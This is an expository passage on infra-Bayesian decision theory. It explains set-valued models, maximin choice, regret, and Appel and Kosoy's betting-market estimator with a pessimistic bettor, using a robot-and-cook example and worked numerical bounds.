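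The robot has good figures for dropped cups but none for the cook's behavior. A set-valued model can represent this. For the hall, it contains a single distribution, with an expected reward of 0.6. For the kitchen, it contains every distribution with a 10% chance of a dropped cup and any split of the other 90% between a clear path and a blocked one, so the expected reward can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.9. The cook may behave differently on every trip and may respond to what the robot did earlier. We call this the open model.

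The sets are convex, which means that if a set contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. Including the mixtures does not make the agent's worst case any worse, because a mixture is never worse than the worse of its two parts.

The robot may also consider narrower models. In the one-in-five model, the chance that the cook blocks the way is never above 20%, so the expected reward in the kitchen is at least 0.81.

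Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why the agent doesn't average over all the distributions in a set. Kosoy replied with the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. A set-valued hypothesis can predict that those bits are 0 and leave the others open, even if no computer could predict the others. An average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the other bits too. An agent that averages is therefore committed to beliefs for which it has no grounds, much like the agent with the coin.

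### Worst-case value, maximin value and regret

Let M(a) be the set that model M gives for action a, and r(a, o) the reward when action a leads to outcome o. The worst-case value of the action is

f_M(a) = min E_μ[r(a, o)],

where E_μ is the average under distribution μ, and the minimum runs over all μ in M(a). The maximin value of the model, max f_M, is the highest worst-case value of any action. Under the open model, the hall has a worst-case value of 0.6 and the kitchen 0.45, so the maximin value is 0.6. Under the one-in-five model, the kitchen's worst-case value is 0.81, and this is also the maximin value.

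A model is true if, in every round and after any history, the environment's distribution for each action lies in the model's set for that action. Several models can be true at once. For example, if the one-in-five model is true, the open model is also true, because it allows everything the one-in-five model allows and more.

Over T rounds, the regret against a model M is

T · max f_M − the agent's expected total reward,

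in whichever environment makes this difference largest while M remains true. A robot that always takes the hall has no regret against the open model. Against the one-in-five model, its regret after 1,000 trips is 810 − 600 = 210.

Research on adversarial environments usually compares the agent with the best single action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid that standard because other researchers had proved that in some multi-step tasks, regret measured this way must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

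### Maximin in decision theory

Choosing the action with the best worst case is an old rule in statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) stated it in terms of losses and thought it reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution over the possible states of the world or does not know what it is.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives an example in which many people choose as if they followed such a rule. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball, and wins $100 if it is that colour.

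| Bet | Expected winnings | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 |
| Black | $0 to $67 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33 to $100 | $33 |
| Black or yellow | $67 | $67 |

Ellsberg found that people very often prefer red to black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first implies that it is below 1/3 and the second implies that it is above 1/3. The worst-case column matches both preferences.

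Ellsberg questioned people informally, not in a controlled experiment. But many of them, including Leonard Savage, stood by their choices after thinking about how these conflicted with the standard axioms of rational choice, which Savage himself had written.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, identified five conditions on preferences that characterize worst-case choice. Their theorem, published in a journal in 1989, shows that a person meets all five exactly when there is a utility scale and a closed convex set of distributions such that the person always prefers the option with the higher worst-case expected utility over that set.

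Three of the conditions are standard. The person can rank all options consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an option that is at least as good in every state of the world is at least as good overall. The fourth, certainty-independence, requires that mixing the same sure payment into two options never reverses the preference between them. The usual independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any third option.

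The fifth condition is uncertainty aversion. If a person is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them must be at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow both have worst-case expected winnings of $0. If the player tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, the chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the urn contains, so the worst-case expected winnings rise to $33. Someone who maximizes ordinary expected utility and is indifferent between the two bets would see no gain in the coin toss.

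The theorem characterizes people who choose by the worst case, but it doesn't prove that anyone should. Gilboa and Schmeidler add that the set can stand for the possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case their conditions imply Wald's rule. *Misspecification Averse Estimation* (2026) applies their theory to choosing an estimation method when the statistical model may be wrong. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) infers convex sets of distributions from several training sets, to allow for data that change once a learned model is in use.

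### Does the worst case ignore likely gains?

Even if the cook has blocked the way on only two of the last 200 trips, a robot that relies on the open model still takes the hall. It earns 0.6 per trip, though the kitchen would probably give about 0.9. Ellsberg made this objection to pure maximin, which he thought ignores probability judgments supported by evidence.

Ellsberg instead proposed scoring each action by a weighted average of its expected reward under the best estimate and in the worst case. The more the person trusts the best estimate, the more weight it gets. Suppose the robot's best estimate is that the cook blocks one trip in ten. The kitchen is then worth 0.855 under the best estimate and 0.45 in the worst case, so the robot chooses it once the weight on the best estimate exceeds about 0.37. Ellsberg imagined a defender of Savage's axioms objecting that this counts the bad possibilities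 twice, since the best estimate already includes them. In Ellsberg's reply, the cautious chooser says that the best estimate has very little evidence behind it.

Kosoy and Appel answer the objection through the choice of models. Their framework, infra-Bayesianism, applies sets of distributions to agents that learn by acting. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) presented it; Diffractor is Appel's online name. An infra-Bayesian agent has many set-valued models and a prior belief over them. To value a policy, it takes the worst case within each model and averages the results across models. If the robot gives equal belief to the open model and the one-in-five model, the kitchen is worth (0.45 + 0.81)/2 = 0.63, and the robot prefers it to the hall. The robot's knowledge about the cook belongs in the narrower models and in the prior. The robot assumes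 the worst only about what a model leaves open, because it has no defensible probabilities there.

This reply depends on which models the robot has. If the open model is the only true one, the guarantee stays at 0.6 no matter how helpful the cook is.

A best estimate can also be worse than none. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a bookmaker, Omega, who picks one of two yes-or-no questions, which Bob may answer or pass. A correct answer wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1, and for each question yes and no are equally likely. Under any single distribution, at least one of the two answers has a probability of 1/2 or more, so Bob always expects to gain at least 0.05 by answering. But Omega knows the correct answers, can predict Bob's, and picks a question he will get wrong if there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens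 a quarter of the time, and he loses 0.475 per round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent whose model allows every way of picking the question finds that answering has a negative worst-case value, and passes.

### Caution within a model, ambition across models

The robot doesn't know which of its models are true, so Appel and Kosoy want its regret to be low against every model on its list. Suppose the regret over 1,000 trips is at most 50 against each. For every true model M, the robot's expected total reward is then at least

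1,000 · max f_M − 50.

The guarantees from all true models hold at once, so the robot earns at least the highest of them. If the one-in-five model is true, the robot earns at least 760. If only the open model is true, it earns at least 550. A robot with low regret on every model therefore earns at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees.

A robot that always took the hall would fail this test, since it would earn only 600 when the one-in-five model is true. It has to try the kitchen often enough to find out whether it can rely on the cook, and go back to the hall if it can't. The agent therefore assumes the worst about whatever a model leaves open, but it still tests models that would let it earn more.

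The guarantee is also only a minimum. Diffractor and Vanessa use the name Murphy for whatever force picks the worst case, and point out that an agent that doesn't face such an adversary will do better than its guarantee.

### Estimates that fit a true model and are still too high

In each round of Appel and Kosoy's scheme, a market of bettors estimates one distribution for each action. Two separate limits describe how good these estimates are.

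The inaccuracy bound, B, limits their distance from a true model. Appel and Kosoy use the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions μ and ν,

D²(μ, ν) = ½ Σ (√μ(o) − √ν(o))²,

where the sum runs over all outcomes o. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. The distance from an estimate to a set is its distance to the nearest member, so it is 0 for any estimate inside the set. B is an inaccuracy bound if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

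Σ E[D²(estimate for a, M(a))] ≤ B

for every model M on the list and every environment in which M is true. This sum runs over the T rounds, and E averages over the actions a the agent might take in each round.

The optimism bound, A, limits the excess of estimated over actual expected rewards. Under the same conditions,

Σ E[estimated reward of a − environment's expected reward for a] ≤ A.

Both sums weight each action by the agent's probability of taking it, so an error about an action it never takes adds nothing.

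The arm from the first section, which pays 0.8 while the agent keeps estimating 0.9, shows why one bound is not enough. Suppose the arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The true model implies only that the arm pays at least 0.7 on average, so the estimate lies inside the model's set. The estimate's distance from the set is therefore 0 in every round, while the excess keeps growing.

Such an estimate can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the model also implies that a second arm gives a reward of exactly 0.85, and the agent estimates this correctly. The maximin value is 0.85, but the agent keeps pulling the arm it estimates at 0.9, so its regret grows by 0.05 per round even though its estimates agree perfectly with a true model.

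This cannot happen if the true model is single-valued, meaning it gives one distribution for each action, which must then be the environment's own. An estimate of 0.9 for an arm worth 0.8 has a squared distance of about 0.01 from the truth, so with B = 10 the agent could keep that estimate for only about 1,000 pulls.

The general argument takes two steps. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected rewards under two distributions differ by at most √2 times their Hellinger distance D. And by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the squared distances over T rounds total at most B, the distances themselves total at most √(T · B). The total excess is therefore at most

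√(2 · T · B).

With B = 10, this is about 447 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.045 per round, and about 0.0045 per round after a million rounds. So for a single-valued model, a bound on inaccuracy also bounds optimism. The argument fails for a set-valued model because a small distance to the set does not imply a small distance to the environment's distribution.

An optimism bound alone would be no better, since an agent could meet it by estimating every reward at 0. The inaccuracy bound rules this out. For the arm that pays at least 0.7, an estimate of 0 is a squared distance of about 0.45 from the model's set, so repeating it would exceed B = 10 within 23 pulls. If both bounds grow more slowly than the number of rounds, the average estimate for an arm the agent keeps pulling must end up between about 0.7 and 0.8.

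The estimate need not fall to the worst case of 0.7. A comment below *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, the online announcement of Appel and Kosoy's paper, corrects a reader on this point, explaining that the estimates only have to avoid being too optimistic about the actual environment. They do not assume that the unobserved parts of the world are hostile.

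## How a market of bettors produces an estimate

The inaccuracy bound requires estimates that stay close to every true model, even though the agent doesn't know which of its models are true. Appel and Kosoy's Robust Universal Estimator gets such estimates from an imaginary betting market. Each model on the list has a bettor with some wealth, who bets on outcomes at odds set by the estimate. If the estimate for an action lies outside a true model's set, that model's bettor can expect to profit.

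The estimator chooses the odds so that the bettors' total wealth is the same after every possible outcome, so one bettor can gain only what others lose. A bettor can't keep profiting forever, because it would eventually hold more than the total wealth. The estimate therefore can't stay far from a true model's set for long.

### Odds that leave nothing to win

Appel and Kosoy took the idea of a market from three earlier lines of work. The oldest is *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005). It describes a game in which Forecaster gives a probability p that the next bit will be 1, and Skeptic bets at the odds this implies. A share costs p and pays 1 if the bit is 1. Skeptic may buy or sell shares, and if he grows rich, the forecasts were poor. Many laws of probability, including the law of large numbers, correspond to a strategy that makes Skeptic rich whenever the forecasts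 and the bits violate the law.

Now suppose Skeptic has to announce, before each forecast, how many shares he would buy or sell at every possible price, and that this number changes continuously with the price. Forecaster can then stop him from ever gaining:

- If Skeptic would trade nothing at some price, Forecaster chooses that price.
- If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster chooses 1, so that a share costs as much as it can ever pay.
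- If Skeptic would sell at every price, Forecaster chooses 0.

These are the only possible cases, because a continuous function that is never zero is either always positive or always negative. If Skeptic buys below 0.6 and sells above it, Forecaster announces 0.6. Forecaster needs no theory of where the bits come from, and the method works even if an opponent chooses each bit after seeing the forecast. *Defensive Forecasting* covers only bits, but *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a lemma by Takemura that extends the result to much more general outcomes.

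The continuity condition prevents Skeptic from switching abruptly from buying to selling at a forecast of 0.5. A Skeptic who could do this would win every round if an opponent made the bit 1 whenever the forecast was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Against a continuous strategy, the forecasts approach 0.5, where Skeptic bets almost nothing.

This method protects Forecaster only against the bets that Skeptic makes. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a tutorial by Perdomo and Recht (2025), shows that if the only requirement is that the average forecast should match the average bit, the method just repeats the previous bit. After T rounds the two averages differ by at most 1/T, but every forecast is 0 or 1.

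Vovk and colleagues got more sensible forecasts with a richer set of bets. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts nearly matched a running average. They fell fairly quickly when 1,000 zeros followed, then rose again when 1,000 ones came next, but paused around 0.5.

### Markets for logic and for incomplete models

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses market prices as probabilities for mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader who uses a reasonably fast computer program and risks a limited amount can earn unlimited profits. Many other properties follow from this one. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The method, now also known as Garrabrant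 induction, is computable but impractical, because it uses its resources inefficiently and its guarantees mostly concern the limit.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies the same idea to set-valued models of a sequence of observations. One of its models covers a sensor with three possible readings and requires only that each reading has a probability of at least 0.1. This model fits any underlying process if the sensor replaces the true reading with a random one 30% of the time.

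In Kosoy's market, each model has gamblers who bet when the forecast lies outside the model's set. Because the set is convex, some bet then makes an expected profit under every distribution in the set. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some forecast leaves the gamblers as a group with no profit. Kosoy also limits how much each gambler can lose, because otherwise one gambler's endless losses could pay for another's endless profits.

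She proved that the forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every true model on the list, which may be infinite as long as its members can be numbered. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the forecaster takes no actions. Appel and Kosoy's estimator handles actions, finds its odds by minimizing a convex function, and has a bound on its total error after any number of rounds.

### The estimator step by step

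Let wᵢ be the wealth share of bettor i, Mᵢ its model, and D the Hellinger distance from the last section. In each round:

1. For every action a, the estimator chooses as its estimate the distribution μ that minimizes Σ wᵢ · 2D²(μ, Mᵢ(a)), where the sum runs over the bettors.
2. The agent takes an action a and observes an outcome o.
3. For each bettor, the estimator finds νᵢ, the distribution in Mᵢ(a) that is nearest to μ.
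4. It multiplies each bettor's wealth by

√(νᵢ(o) / μ(o)) + D²(μ, νᵢ).

The pessimistic bettor adds a term of its own to the sum in step 1 and has a different payoff.

The estimate is a compromise between the bettors' models, and the richer a bettor is, the closer the estimate is to its model. The function in step 1 is convex, so any local minimum a numerical search finds is also a global minimum.

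A bettor tends to gain when νᵢ gives the outcome a higher probability than the estimate does. The second term in the payoff makes the bet fair, so if outcomes followed the estimate, each bettor's wealth would be multiplied by 1 on average. This factor is never negative, so no bettor can go into debt.

If the estimate already lies in a model's set, the nearest distribution is the estimate itself, so the factor is 1 whatever happens and the bettor doesn't bet. A bettor also doesn't bet on anything its model leaves open. For the robot in the kitchen, the open model fixes only the 10% chance of a dropped cup. The nearest distribution in its set divides the other 90% between a clear path and a blocked one in the same proportion as the estimate does. The bettor's payoff is therefore the same whether or not the cook blocks the way, and the bettor bets only on whether the robot drops the cup.

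For the same reason, these bettors can't correct an estimate that is too high but still lies inside the true model's set. The pessimistic bettor is meant to correct that error.

In each round, only bets on the action the agent took pay out. But each bettor has one wealth share for all actions, so a bettor that predicts well in the hall also gains influence over the estimate for the kitchen.

### A worked round

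Suppose an arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 and there are two bettors with equal wealth. The chance of a reward is 0.4 under one bettor's model and 0.8 under the other's. This example leaves out the other kinds of bettor. The weighted sum in step 1 is lowest at an estimate of about 0.61, where the squared distance to each model is 0.022.

If the arm gives a reward, the first bettor's factor is √(0.4/0.61) + 0.022, or about 0.83. The second bettor's is √(0.8/0.61) + 0.022, or about 1.17.

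| | Bettor at 0.4 | Bettor at 0.8 | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before the round | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Factor after a reward | 0.83 | 1.17 | |
| Share after a reward | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Factor after no reward | 1.26 | 0.74 | |
| Share after no reward | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

In both cases the shares still add up to 1. If the true chance of a reward is 0.8, then on average the second bettor gains about 8% in this round and the first loses about 8%.

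### Why the total wealth never changes

Wealth is conserved because the estimate is at a minimum. At the lowest point of a smooth function, the rate of change is zero in every direction.

Pick any outcome o, and consider a small step that takes probability away from o and spreads it over all the outcomes in proportion to μ. The squared distance D²(μ, νᵢ) equals 1 − Σ √(μ(o′)νᵢ(o′)), where the sum runs over all outcomes o′. Differentiating 2D² along this step gives

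√(νᵢ(o) / μ(o)) − Σ √(μ(o′)νᵢ(o′)).

The sum in this expression is 1 − D²(μ, νᵢ), so the whole expression equals bettor i's factor for outcome o, minus 1. The nearest distribution νᵢ may also shift as μ moves, but this doesn't affect the rate of change because νᵢ already minimizes the distance.

Since the weighted sum in step 1 is at its minimum, these rates of change, weighted by wealth share, must add up to zero:

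Σ wᵢ · (factor of bettor i − 1) = 0.

The shares add up to 1 before the round, so they also add up to 1 afterwards. This holds for any outcome o, so total wealth stays the same.

The proof assumes that the estimate gives every outcome a nonzero probability, because otherwise the payoff formula could divide by zero. For example, if every bettor's model gave a reward probability 1, the estimate would too, and the formula would divide by zero the first time the arm gave no reward.

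Appel and Kosoy therefore add a uniform bettor, whose model makes all outcomes equally likely. This ensures that the estimate gives every outcome some probability. If it gave an outcome none, moving a tiny amount x of probability to that outcome would bring the estimate closer to the uniform bettor's model by an amount proportional to √x, and would raise the other terms by at most an amount proportional to x, which is far smaller. The original estimate would therefore not be at the minimum. The uniform bettor's factor is always positive, so that bettor never runs out of wealth.

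Even a very small share is enough. Suppose the uniform bettor holds 0.1% of the wealth, and a bettor whose model makes a reward certain holds the rest. The estimate then gives the arm about one chance in two thousand of paying nothing. If the arm does pay nothing, the uniform bettor's wealth grows about a thousandfold, so it holds almost all the wealth and the next estimate is close to 0.5.

### From conserved wealth to accurate estimates

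Let |H| be the number of models on the list. Each model's bettor starts with a share of 1/(2|H|), so together these bettors hold half the wealth. Nearly all of the other half goes to the pessimistic bettor. Appel and Kosoy prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total expected squared distance from the estimates to a true model's sets is at most

B = ln(2|H| / δ).

The proof follows the wealth of a true model's bettor and has four steps.

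The bettor's final share is its starting share multiplied by all its factors. No share can exceed 1, so the product of the factors is at most 2|H|, and the sum of their logarithms is at most ln(2|H|).

Second, luck can hide only so much of an expected profit. In each round, divide 1/factor by the average it was expected to have. The product of these ratios over all rounds has an average of 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/δ with a probability of at most δ. Taking logarithms, the sum from the first step is therefore very likely to be at least

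−Σ ln E[1/factor] − ln(1/δ),

where this sum runs over the rounds and E averages over the agent's actions and the environment's outcomes.

The third step shows that E[1/factor] is at most 1 − D², averaged over D, where D is the distance from the estimate to the true model's set; that is, E[1/factor] ≤ 1 − E[D²]. Dropping the second term of the payoff formula gives 1/factor ≤ √(μ(o)/ν(o)), where ν is the distribution in the set nearest the estimate. If outcomes followed ν, this square root would average exactly 1 − D². But the environment can choose any distribution in the set. Because the set is convex, it contains the whole line from ν to the chosen distribution, and no point on that line is closer to the estimate than ν. The derivative of the distance along the line is therefore nonnegative at ν, which implies that the square root's average under the chosen distribution is no higher than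 under ν. The bettor therefore profits whichever distribution the environment chooses, even if the choice changes every round.

Finally, −ln(1 − x) is at least x. The total expected squared distance is therefore at most ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ), which is the bound.

With 100 models and δ = 0.05, B is about 8.3. It rises to only 17.5 with a million models, and it does not depend on the number of rounds. Suppose the estimate always stayed at a squared distance of 0.01 from a true model's set. With 100 models, that model's bettor would start with 1/200 of the wealth, and its wealth would typically grow by at least 1% per round, so it would hold all the wealth after about 530 rounds. Allowing for bad luck raises the limit to about 830 rounds.

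### Comparison with Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating can also take the form of a betting market. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies bettors who each have a fixed belief about a yes-or-no event and stake the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. The market price is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. After each outcome, a bettor's wealth is multiplied by the bettor's probability for that outcome and divided by the market's probability for it. Wealth shares therefore change according to Bayes' rule, just as degrees of belief do in Bayesian updating.

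In one simulation, 100 such bettors started with equal wealth and random beliefs. After 15 rounds, in which the event occurred 10 times, the distribution of wealth matched the Bayesian answer almost perfectly.

In the worked round above, such a market would set the estimate at 0.60 instead of 0.61. A reward would multiply the two bettors' wealth by 0.67 and 1.33, leaving them with shares of 1/3 and 2/3. The ratio of their wealth would double, while in Appel and Kosoy's market it rises by about 40%. Appel and Kosoy's factor is close to the square root of the Bayesian one, so wealth shifts about half as fast on a log scale.

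The two methods have similar guarantees. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the market's total logarithmic loss, a standard measure of forecasting error, is at most ln(1/w) more than that of any bettor with a starting share of w. This holds for every sequence of outcomes. For 100 bettors with equal starting shares, ln(1/w) is about 4.6. Appel and Kosoy describe their B as close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating with single-valued models. They generalize the theory in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021), which also proves a limit for single-valued models that grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

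Bayes' rule and Appel and Kosoy's estimator differ mainly in which models they can use. Bayes' rule requires the probability that each model gave the outcome, and a set-valued model doesn't give a single probability. Appel and Kosoy's estimator uses the nearest distribution in the set, and which one is nearest depends on the current estimate.

A Bayesian predictor can do something similar if its hypotheses can refer to its own forecasts. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, considers a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that ordinary Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction that favours hypotheses with short descriptions, can fail to learn this pattern.

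Kusum instead uses a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that programs can query about each other's probable outputs without contradiction. A hypothesis can then make its own predictions for the even bits and copy the predictor's forecasts for the odd ones. It does as well as the predictor on the odd bits, so it gains on the predictor if its rule for the even bits is better. Its total gain has a limit that depends on the length of its description, much as a bettor's total gain depends on its starting share. Kusum proves that if a model sets computable lower and upper limits on the probability of each bit, the predictor's forecasts approach those limits with probability 1 in every environment whose probabilities stay within them.

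### Infinitely many models

The bound ln(2|H|/δ) is useless if the list of models is infinite. In that case, Appel and Kosoy replace the list with a finite selection, so that every model on the original list is within a small Hellinger distance η of a selected one, for every action. The smallest number of models needed is the covering number, N(η).

The selected models may all be slightly wrong, so there might be no true model among them. To fix this, the estimator enlarges each selected model's sets to include every distribution within a distance η. If some model on the original list is true, the enlarged version of a selected model near it is also true, because its sets contain everything the true model allows. The proof for single-valued models has no such step, since it can't turn a nearly correct model into a correct one by making it less precise. Running the market on the enlarged models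 gives

B = 2 ln(2N(η) / δ) + 8Tη²,

for whatever η makes this smallest. A small η needs more models, and a large one makes each model vaguer.

Suppose each model implies that an arm gives a reward of 1 with probability at least c, where c can be any number from 0 to 1. For 10,000 rounds and η = 0.01, 56 models are enough. With δ = 0.05, B is about 23, or 0.0023 per round. For a million rounds and η = 0.001, the market needs 556 models and B is about 28. In general, B grows in proportion to the number of free parameters in the models times the logarithm of the number of rounds.

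The computation required grows much faster. With ten arms that each have their own c, B is only about 96 after 10,000 rounds, but the market needs 56¹⁰ bettors, or about 3 × 10¹⁷. Appel and Kosoy do not claim their method is efficient.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which an agent can avoid this computation. In their setting, the arms and outcomes are points in a ball, the reward is a linear function of both, and each model is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The simpler of their algorithms stores a single ellipsoid rather than a separate record for each model. The ellipsoid describes which average outcomes seem possible, and the algorithm enlarges it whenever the average outcome over a long run of pulls falls outside. Their main algorithm runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows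 roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. But they prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for those almost certainly doesn't exist.

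## The pessimistic bettor and the size of its stake

Appel and Kosoy add a bettor that has no model and always bets that the reward will fall short of the estimate. Its purpose is to correct estimates that are too high but still lie inside a true model's set.

### How the bettor acts on the estimate

The pessimistic bettor has two roles. Before the agent acts, it pulls the estimates down. For each action a, the estimator chooses the distribution μ that minimizes

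Σ wᵢ · 2D²(μ, Mᵢ(a)) + w · λ · E_μ[r(a, o)],

where the sum runs over all the other bettors, w is the pessimistic bettor's wealth share and λ is its stake. The last term is smaller when the estimated reward is lower. The pull is stronger if the pessimist is richer or its stake is larger, but it does not depend on where the estimate currently is. A model's bettor doesn't pull at all while the estimate is inside its set, and pulls harder the further outside the estimate gets.

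After the outcome, the estimator multiplies the pessimist's wealth by

1 + λ · (estimated reward − received reward).

With a stake of λ = 0.1 and an estimate of 0.9, the pessimist gains 9% of its wealth if the reward is 0 and loses 1% if the reward is 1. If the arm gives a reward 90% of the time, these gains and losses cancel on average. If it gives a reward less often, the pessimist profits on average. The stake is never more than 1/2, so each bet multiplies the pessimist's wealth by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, and the pessimist can't go into debt.

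As in the last section, the pessimist's payoff comes from the rate at which its term in the sum changes as probability moves away from the observed outcome. This rate is λ times the estimated reward minus the received reward. Total wealth therefore stays constant with the pessimist in the market.

The pessimist has the same wealth share for every action, so if it gains wealth because one arm gives a lower reward than expected, it also gains influence over the estimates for all the other arms.

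### An arm that pays more than its model guarantees

Suppose the agent spends 10,000 rounds pulling the arm that pays 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and a true model implies only that the arm pays at least 0.7 on average. For that many rounds, Appel and Kosoy's formula gives a stake of about 0.0083. Without the uniform bettor, the model's bettor and the pessimist each start with half the wealth.

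Any estimate from 0.7 to 1 suits the model's bettor. The pessimist is the only one pulling in that range, so the estimate slides to the bottom of it. Just below 0.7, the model's bettor begins to pull back. If the estimate is a small distance s below 0.7, twice its squared Hellinger distance from the model's set is about s²/0.84. The two pulls balance at

s ≈ 0.42 · λ · w / (1 − w).

With equal wealth, s is about 0.0035, so the estimate settles near 0.6965.

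The pessimist then loses about 0.25% of its wealth to the model's bettor if the arm gives a reward, and gains about 0.58% if it doesn't. Because the arm gives a reward 80% of the time, the pessimist loses about 0.09% per round on average. By the end of the 10,000 rounds, it typically holds about 0.01% of the wealth, and the estimate has risen from 0.6965 to almost exactly 0.7.

### How an estimate of 0.9 comes down

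Without a pessimist, the estimate could get stuck at 0.9 if we added a second, false model that gives this arm a 90% chance of a reward. The estimate would be exactly 0.9, because that is the only value at which neither bettor would bet. No outcome would then change their wealth, so the estimate would stay at 0.9 forever.

With a pessimist in the market, the pessimist starts with half the wealth and each model's bettor starts with a quarter. The first estimate is about 0.897. The true model's bettor still doesn't bet, so the false model's bettor has to take the other side of the pessimist's bets. The rewards fall short of the estimates by about 0.1 on average, and the pessimist's wealth grows by about 0.08% per round at the expense of the false model's bettor.

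The estimate hardly moves at first. It is still about 0.88 when the share of the false model's bettor has fallen to 5%, but only about 0.78 when that share is 1.5%. The fall takes roughly 500 rounds, during which the estimates exceed the rewards by a total of about 50. Once the estimate is below 0.8, the pessimist loses on average, and some of what it loses goes back to the false model's bettor, so the estimate can rise again for a while.

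The pessimist starts with half the wealth, so its wealth can at most double. The estimates therefore cannot stay at 0.9 for all 10,000 rounds, because the pessimist's wealth would then grow about 3,900-fold. At that rate, it would hold all the wealth after about 840 rounds.

### From limited wealth to limited optimism

The same reasoning gives a general limit on how much the estimates can exceed the rewards in total. In a given round, x is the estimated reward for the action the agent took minus the reward it received.

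As in the proof of the inaccuracy bound, no share can exceed 1. The pessimist starts with one half, so the product of its factors is at most 2, and therefore

Σ ln(1 + λx) ≤ ln 2,

where the sum runs over the T rounds.

The next step replaces the logarithm with something simpler. For any z of at least −1/2,

ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z².

Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008) give a short proof in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*. The left side minus the right side has slope z(1 + 2z)/(1 + z), which is negative between −1/2 and 0 and positive above 0, so the difference is smallest at z = 0, where it is zero.

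Since λ is at most 1/2 and x lies between −1 and 1, the inequality applies to z = λx. It gives λ Σ x − λ² Σ x² ≤ ln 2. Each x² is at most 1, so the squares add up to at most T. Dividing by λ gives

Σ x ≤ ln(2)/λ + Tλ.

This limit is certain, but it concerns the rewards the agent happened to receive, for the actions it happened to take. The optimism bound, A, concerns expected rewards, averaged over the actions the agent might have taken. In a single round the two can differ because of luck, but given everything that happened before, the difference averages zero. Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums like this one, in which each term may depend on earlier rounds. Since x varies within a range of width 2, the accumulated luck is at most √(2T ln(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Adding this to the previous limit gives

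A ≤ ln(2)/λ + Tλ + √(2T ln(1/δ)).

The proof does not require any model to be true. Suppose the arm's only model implies an average reward of at least 0.7, but the actual average is 0.6. The inaccuracy bound, B, does not apply here because it covers only true models. The pessimist still profits while the estimate is above 0.6, and holds nearly all the wealth within roughly 1,000 rounds. The estimate then settles near 0.6, where the model's bettor has about 4% of the wealth left.

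### Choosing the stake

The stake affects only the first two terms of the bound. The table shows these terms for 10,000 rounds and how long the pessimist would take to double its wealth if the estimate for the arm that pays 0.8 stayed at 0.9.

| Stake λ | ln(2)/λ | Tλ | Sum | Rounds to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 10 | 703 | 6,900 |
| 0.0083 | 83 | 83 | 167 | 840 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1,000 | 1,007 | 75 |

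With a small stake, the pessimist gains wealth too slowly, and a large excess can build up before the pessimist controls the estimate. With a large stake, it reacts quickly but loses more wealth to chance. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 and the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, so that the estimate is correct on average. A pessimist with stake λ alternately loses and gains a fraction λ/2 of its wealth, so each pair of rounds multiplies its wealth by 1 − λ²/4. After 10,000 rounds, a pessimist with a stake of 0.0083 has lost about 8% of its wealth, while one with a stake of 0.1 has lost more than 99.99%. Losses like these could cancel the pessimist's gains from a steady overestimate, which would then go undetected.

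The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

λ = √(ln(2)/T).

Appel and Kosoy use the smaller of this value and 1/2, which is smaller only when there are fewer than three rounds. With this value, the two terms add up to 2√(T ln 2). The choice need not be precise, since doubling or halving the best stake raises the sum by only a quarter.

With δ = 0.01, the third term is about 304, so the whole bound for 10,000 rounds is about 470, or 0.047 per round. The third term, which accounts for luck, is almost two thirds of the bound, and no choice of stake can reduce it. The bound grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so for a million rounds it is about 4,700, or 0.0047 per round.

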